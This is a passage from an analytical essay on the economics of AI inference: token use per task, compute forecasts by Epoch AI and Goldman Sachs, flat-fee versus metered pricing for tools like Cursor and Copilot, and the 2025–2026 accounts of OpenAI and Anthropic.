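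This doesn't fully answer Ord, who expects the delay itself to grow. If the first models able to do each new kind of job became twice as expensive every year, relative to a person, while prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the delay would lengthen by four to five months a year. Each job would still become cheap fairly soon, but practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. The flat cost ratio in METR's data suggests that this rise in relative cost hadn't begun. Epoch AI also expects that prices may fall more slowly, because a model below a certain size may never make a good agent.

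In February 2026, Ord predicted an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026 (Tremlett and Ord, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, 2026). He added that METR's horizons might keep growing anyway, partly through higher spending, because the benchmark takes little account of cost. One participant questioned whether wages are the right measure, since a task that takes twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, and customers might then reasonably accept a rising cost ratio.

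### From one task to total compute

A forecast of how much computing power the world will need for inference has to combine four quantities:

total inference compute = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × compute per token

Moderate changes in users, tasks per user, and tokens per task can greatly increase compute use because their effects multiply. If the number of users grows by half, each user gives AI twice as many tasks, and each task takes four times as many tokens, token use rises 12-fold. If compute per token falls to a third of its earlier level, total compute still rises fourfold.

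Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the compute per token at about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's active parameters (the internal numbers it uses to process that token), plus an amount that grows with the length of the context (the text it has to take into account). Long agent sessions are therefore expensive to serve, both because they contain more tokens and because each token takes more compute.

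### The Jevons effect and Bain's figures

Cheaper tokens can increase total spending on AI if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves, for example, use has to more than double. Rogelberg recounts that the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar effect in 1865. Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given job, but coal consumption rose sharply.

Figures from the consultancy Bain & Company meet this condition. Its *How token economics will change opex* reports that the cost of tokens fell by half between December 2024 and December 2025, while use "grew by 4.5 times". Rogelberg gives the growth as 450%, which would make use 5.5 times its earlier level and spending 2.75 times (0.5 × 5.5). If Bain meant that use rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, spending rose to 2.25 times.

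Neither total shows whether AI now needs more tokens per task. Suppose a company started with 1,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, and the price then fell to $5. All three later cases below match the 450% figure.

| | Tasks | Tokens per task | Total spending | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10,000 | $100 | $0.10 |
| After: more tasks | 5,500 | 10,000 | $275 | $0.05 |
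| After: longer tasks | 1,000 | 55,000 | $275 | $0.275 |
| After: some of both | 2,750 | 20,000 | $275 | $0.10 |

The cost per task halves in the first case and nearly triples in the second. Bain says the effective cost per task often stays flat, as in the third case.

The figures also don't show that lower prices caused the growth. Bain attributes it to customers moving to the newest model, agents using more tokens per query, and teams finding new uses. Of these, the new uses fit Jevons's explanation best. Customers might have upgraded and given agents harder work even if prices had stayed the same, because the models had improved.

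### How forecasts treat tokens per task

Epoch AI's May 2026 forecast held the size of each request fixed. It estimated how many tokens the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million if each had 128,000 tokens of input and the same output. A request with 16 times as much input therefore takes about 40 times as much capacity.

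Epoch AI projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for requests of a given length. Its rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens that Google processes, were growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would outgrow supply by a factor of nearly three a year. But the indicators combine more users, more tasks and longer tasks, and they don't distinguish small models from large ones. The shortage will be worse than the token totals suggest if the growth comes mainly from long agent sessions, but there may be no shortage if it comes from short answers by small models. Epoch AI reported on its *Data Insights* page in November 2026 that capacity for agents had grown faster than projected, rising 4.6-fold in a year, although raw computing capacity had risen only 2.6-fold.

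Goldman Sachs, by contrast, tried to estimate tokens per task directly by simulating agents doing jobs such as booking travel and counting the tokens at each step. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month. That is about 2.2-fold a year, far slower than Epoch AI's indicators. Goldman's figures also imply a lower starting point of about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, while Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 13 quadrillion a month.

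Longer tasks account for most of the growth Goldman expects in consumers' token use. Langer (2026), in *Ny stor analyse af næste fase i AI-revolutionen*, reproduces extracts from the bank's full report, which forecasts a rise from about 5 billion AI queries a day in 2025 to 23 billion in 2030. Up to 30% of the 2030 queries would go to agents, which would use 60 quadrillion tokens a month. That works out at roughly 290,000 tokens per agent query, about 170 times the 2025 average of 1,715 for all queries, while the number of queries grows less than fivefold. Some of the agents' tokens wouldn't belong to any query, because Goldman expects many agents to run constantly in the background, monitoring a person's email or calendar.

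Forecasters who count only the messages people send will miss much of the demand for inference. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) models a university with 20,000 students. In its high-use scenario for 2030, each visible message leads to about 2.2 calls to a model. The extra text from tools and automated workflows accounts for 43% of the electricity used for inference, and ordinary chat accounts for only 2%.

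The number of tokens per task is also hard to estimate. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* estimates the electricity AI would need from the amount of human work it might do. The result depends more on tokens per workday than on any other assumption. The first version used about 140 million tokens per eight-hour day, at $5 per million. After a reader pointed to data from real agent use, the revised version used about 10 million tokens at $1 per million. The cost of a day's work fell from $700 to $10, and the estimated electricity use fell by the same factor of 70. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a human engineer's day costs $960, so the revision lowered the implied ratio of AI to human cost from 73% to about 1%.

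## Can companies sell reasoning models and agents at a profit?

A company that sells an AI service for $20 a month collects $20 from each subscriber, but its token costs depend on how much they use the service. Suppose it has 100 subscribers. Ninety ask occasional questions and use $5 of tokens a month each, while ten run agents and use $100 each. The company takes in $2,000, spends $1,450 and keeps $550. If the ten then give their agents longer jobs and use $300 each, the company spends $3,450 and loses $1,450 on the same revenue.

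Raising the fee may not help. The company would have to charge everyone $34.50 to break even, and people who use $5 of tokens have good reason to leave at that price. As they leave, the fee needed to cover the remaining subscribers' costs rises.

### The trouble with flat fees

Ethan Ding's claim in *Tokens are getting more expensive* (2025) that no flat price can work rests on this mismatch. Ding assumed that an agent running around the clock would use $72 of tokens a day, which comes to about $2,160 a month per subscriber. He argues that sellers offer flat fees anyway because consumers hate metered billing and would rather overpay for unlimited use than get a surprise bill. In a passage that Birchtree quotes, Ding adds that a seller who charges by the token has to compete with rivals whose investors subsidize unlimited use at $20 a month.

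This is a strong argument against unlimited plans. But a seller can keep the flat fee and cap usage, which limits the loss on each subscriber.

In 2025, sellers began to tie prices to use or to limit use. The coding tool Cursor, which relied mainly on Anthropic's models, was sending all its revenue to Anthropic, according to a report that Zitron cites. Cursor changed its flat-rate tiers to reflect how much people used. Anthropic introduced rate limits, which restrict use over a given period, to restrain its heaviest subscribers. Zitron called the limits a bad sign. Crespo replied that every service of this kind has them, and that Zitron treats flat fees without limits and metered fees with limits as equally damning. Still, a subscriber who hits a new limit gets less for the same money.

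GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, went further with its coding assistant, Copilot. Subscribers used to get a fixed number of requests a month, but from June 2026 a $19 subscription buys $19 of tokens. Zitron, in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, quotes GitHub's explanation that Copilot had grown from an assistant in a text editor into an agent that runs long coding sessions. Users could pay the same for a quick question as for a session of several hours, and GitHub said it had absorbed much of the extra cost.

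Zitron thinks GitHub is using agents as an excuse. In 2023, well before the change, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Copilot cost users $10 a month and lost more than $20 a month on the average user, and as much as $80 on some. Both explanations can be right, because the price was too low from the start and agents then widened the gap between light and heavy users. One Copilot user estimated that one request under the old plan used about $11 of tokens. The plan allowed 300 requests a month, so a subscriber whose requests were all that large would have used about $3,300 of tokens.

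### Will customers pay by the token?

Billing by use protects the seller from heavy users. Zitron argued in 2025 that AI companies would still lose money, because useful results take more compute than people or businesses can afford. One example was a Cursor user who spent nearly $4 in a few minutes on a to-do list for the model to follow. A seller that charges more than its costs makes money on each sale, so Zitron's argument holds only if customers refuse to pay that price.

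Crespo thinks sellers don't need the cost per task to fall, and would probably do better if spending kept rising. A television shop adds a percentage to what it pays for each set, so it earns more when customers buy more expensive ones. In Crespo's example, someone willing to pay OpenAI $50 a month might pay Cursor $52 for the same models in a more convenient tool. Crespo thinks this is much better for Cursor than competing for a share of a $2 bill. But $2 out of $52 is a margin of less than 4%, and Cursor would have to pay its programmers out of that.

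For Crespo's argument to work, customers must value the result above its metered price, and the seller must be able to keep a margin despite competition. Suppose a job is worth $10 to the customer and uses $4 of tokens. A seller who adds 25% charges $5 and earns $1. If the job later needs $8 of tokens, the same markup raises the price to $10 and the profit to $2, but the customer no longer gains anything by buying. If a rival offers to do the job for $8.20, the seller can earn at most 20 cents, however much the customer values the work.

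Some evidence suggests that customers accept higher bills. Replit, which sells an agent that writes software, changed its pricing in 2025. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company saw no "significant churn or slowdown in revenue". This is the company's own account of one price change, and it doesn't show whether Replit made a profit.

Other customers have found the bills hard to control. Zitron reports that Uber's technology chief said the company had spent its whole 2026 AI budget within a few months. The spending shows that employees wanted to use the tools, but not whether the work was worth the money.

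Anthropic's guide for customers gives a better idea of ordinary use. In April 2026 it put the average cost of its coding agent, Claude Code, at about $13 per developer per working day, up from $6 in the previous version, and under $30 for 90% of users. Zitron uses the $30 figure to calculate a bill of $7,560 a year per developer, which few would reach. Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 a month comes to $1,800 to $3,000 a year. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer, the agent covers its average daily cost if it saves a developer six and a half minutes a day.

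The heaviest users need far larger savings. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The top 1% of firms spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI, which would buy 60 hours of an engineer's time. These firms provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and in August 2026 they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%.

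Ramp also found that the effective price businesses pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. This price is an average across all the models they use, so it falls when sellers cut prices or customers switch to cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and the share of use going to frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month. Cheaper tokens weaken Zitron's case because they make it easier for customers to justify using AI, but they also put pressure on sellers' margins, which is a problem for Crespo's case. Anthropic was still getting 90 cents per million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 48, but Ramp's chief economist thought this advantage was shrinking.

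List prices for some of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, rose even as the average fell. Tunguz estimates that Google's prices have been tripling each year. Scarce computing power helps sellers keep prices up. In another post, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company wouldn't be able to meet all its demand in 2026. But the premium for a new model can disappear within weeks, as Astra's did when OpenAI released a much cheaper model that performed nearly as well.

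OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. Customers would then know the price in advance, but OpenAI would pay for failed attempts and unexpectedly long runs, much as it does under a flat fee.

### What OpenAI's accounts show

Whether AI companies make money depends on the measure. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI company are mostly inference. Overall profit also subtracts the costs of staff, marketing and training new models.

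Zitron argues that Anthropic let subscribers use $8 or more of compute for every dollar they paid. The estimate appears to value tokens at Anthropic's list price rather than at what they cost to produce. If producing them cost 40% of the list price, $8 of tokens would cost Anthropic $3.20, and it would lose $2.20 rather than $7 for each dollar that subscriber paid. Many subscribers also never reach their usage limits, so they cost Anthropic less.

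Zitron's reporting made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. The direct cost of earning that revenue rose from $2.7 billion to $7.5 billion, according to 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*. Gross margin therefore rose from about 27% to about 43%.

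In 2025, Zitron put OpenAI's 2024 margin at 10% and doubted a leaked figure of 48% for 2025. The margin in OpenAI's accounts is closer to the leaked figure, but it depends on how the company classifies its computing bills. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion and counted about $6 billion of that as a direct cost of revenue, $10.6 billion as research and $0.5 billion as sales and marketing. Moving the sales and marketing payment to direct costs would lower the margin to 39%.

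OpenAI nevertheless made an operating loss of $20.9 billion, mainly because it spent $19.2 billion on research and development. Zitron objects that gross margin is misleading because it leaves out this spending. He has a point, since a company whose customers want the best model can't stop training new ones. But this doesn't show that inference loses money. At a 43% gross margin, new customers help pay for the research, whereas they would add to the loss if OpenAI lost money on serving them. At that margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover its other costs in 2025, nearly five times what it had.

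### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published its finances in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. An amended version in November added third-quarter figures. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and the research firm Sacra.

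| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Share of revenue left after compute | 52% | 42% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, but it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. In April, at the start of that quarter, Zitron wrote that nobody could explain how Anthropic would become profitable.

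Sacra points out that the shares of revenue left after compute aren't gross margins, because the compute figure includes spending on things other than serving customers. Inference alone must cost less. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher margin of 85%, but that figure must leave out most of Anthropic's compute, which took 48% of revenue even in the second quarter. Some direct costs are also unclear. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that it doesn't disclose what it pays each company.

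Anthropic blames the third-quarter decline mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. Its costs can therefore rise even when its models become more efficient. A charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations also contributed to the operating loss. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $4.1 billion in the first nine months, excluding such donations, share-based pay and settlement costs. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026) puts its official net loss for the same period at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment to its financing agreements, unrelated to inference.

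The bigger risk is the compute that Anthropic has promised to buy. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. To keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need about $120 billion of revenue on that $70 billion, compared with $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of the contracts can't be cancelled, while Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore has fixed costs and uncertain revenue, the reverse of a flat-fee seller's position.

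Zitron also doubts that the companies that rent out data centres can make money. If they can't, AI companies may be paying too little for compute, and their costs will have to rise. Zitron's model of a 100-megawatt data centre gives a gross margin of about minus 40%. However, it subtracts both the yearly depreciation of the equipment ($521 million) and the repayments on the loan that bought most of it ($649 million), so it counts much of the purchase twice. On the same figures, the centre takes in $1,063 million a year and spends $316 million on running costs and $649 million on the loan, which leaves a thin surplus of nearly $100 million if the centre is always full.

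In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) found that Zitron's forecasts that had come due were generally wrong. For example, Zitron had ridiculed Google's goal of 500 million Gemini users, and Gemini reached 750 million. Luu used ChatGPT to find the predictions, read the posts behind them and left out those that were too vague to score. Luu expects the review to contain mistakes. This record is a good reason to check Zitron's figures, but GitHub's decision still supports the argument about flat fees.

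### Three kinds of seller

Rising token use affects sellers differently. Suppose each customer runs ten jobs a month, and each job initially uses $1 of tokens at list price, which cost the model's developer 50 cents to produce. A year later, customers of the developer and of a reseller that charges a flat rate want longer jobs that each use $3 of tokens. A third firm's customers still run the same jobs, but a cheaper model can now do each one for 20 cents.

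| Seller | Monthly revenue per customer | Cost of tokens | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate reseller | $20, then $20 | $10, then $30 | $10, then a loss of $10 |
| Developer that bills by use | $10, then $30 | $5, then $15 | $5, then $15 |
| Product with fixed needs | $20, then $20 | $10, then $2 | $10, then $18 |

Resellers are in the weakest position, especially when their supplier sells a rival product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Cursor had a gross margin of minus 23% in January 2026, or minus 31% with non-paying users included, according to Zitron. The margin reportedly turned positive later. Cursor has trained its own model from an open-weight Chinese one, so it no longer has to buy all its model access from Anthropic or OpenAI.

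The developer's profit triples only if customers think the longer jobs are worth $3 each. If a rival forces it to halve its price, its gross profit disappears. The developer also has to pay for training the next model.

A company with fixed needs benefits most directly from the falling price of a given level of capability, but it is uncertain how many products have fixed needs. *Ways to think about token pricing* raises the question of how much use smaller, cheaper models can handle and how much benefits from frontier models. Notion, whose AI features include search and meeting notes, may be a good candidate, though Zitron cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that AI costs had cut its profit margins by 10% by 2025. That could mean a tenth of the margin or ten percentage points. A software company that kept 90 cents of each dollar of revenue before would still keep 81 cents in the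 first case and 80 in the second.

Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, cut its costs by training the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 for its own work. The trained model fully completed 15 of 100 legal tasks at a total cost of $84, or $5.60 per completed task. Claude Opus fully completed 14 at a total cost of $954, or about $68 per completed task. Competitors can train the same model, so Harvey may eventually have to pass much of the saving on to its customers.
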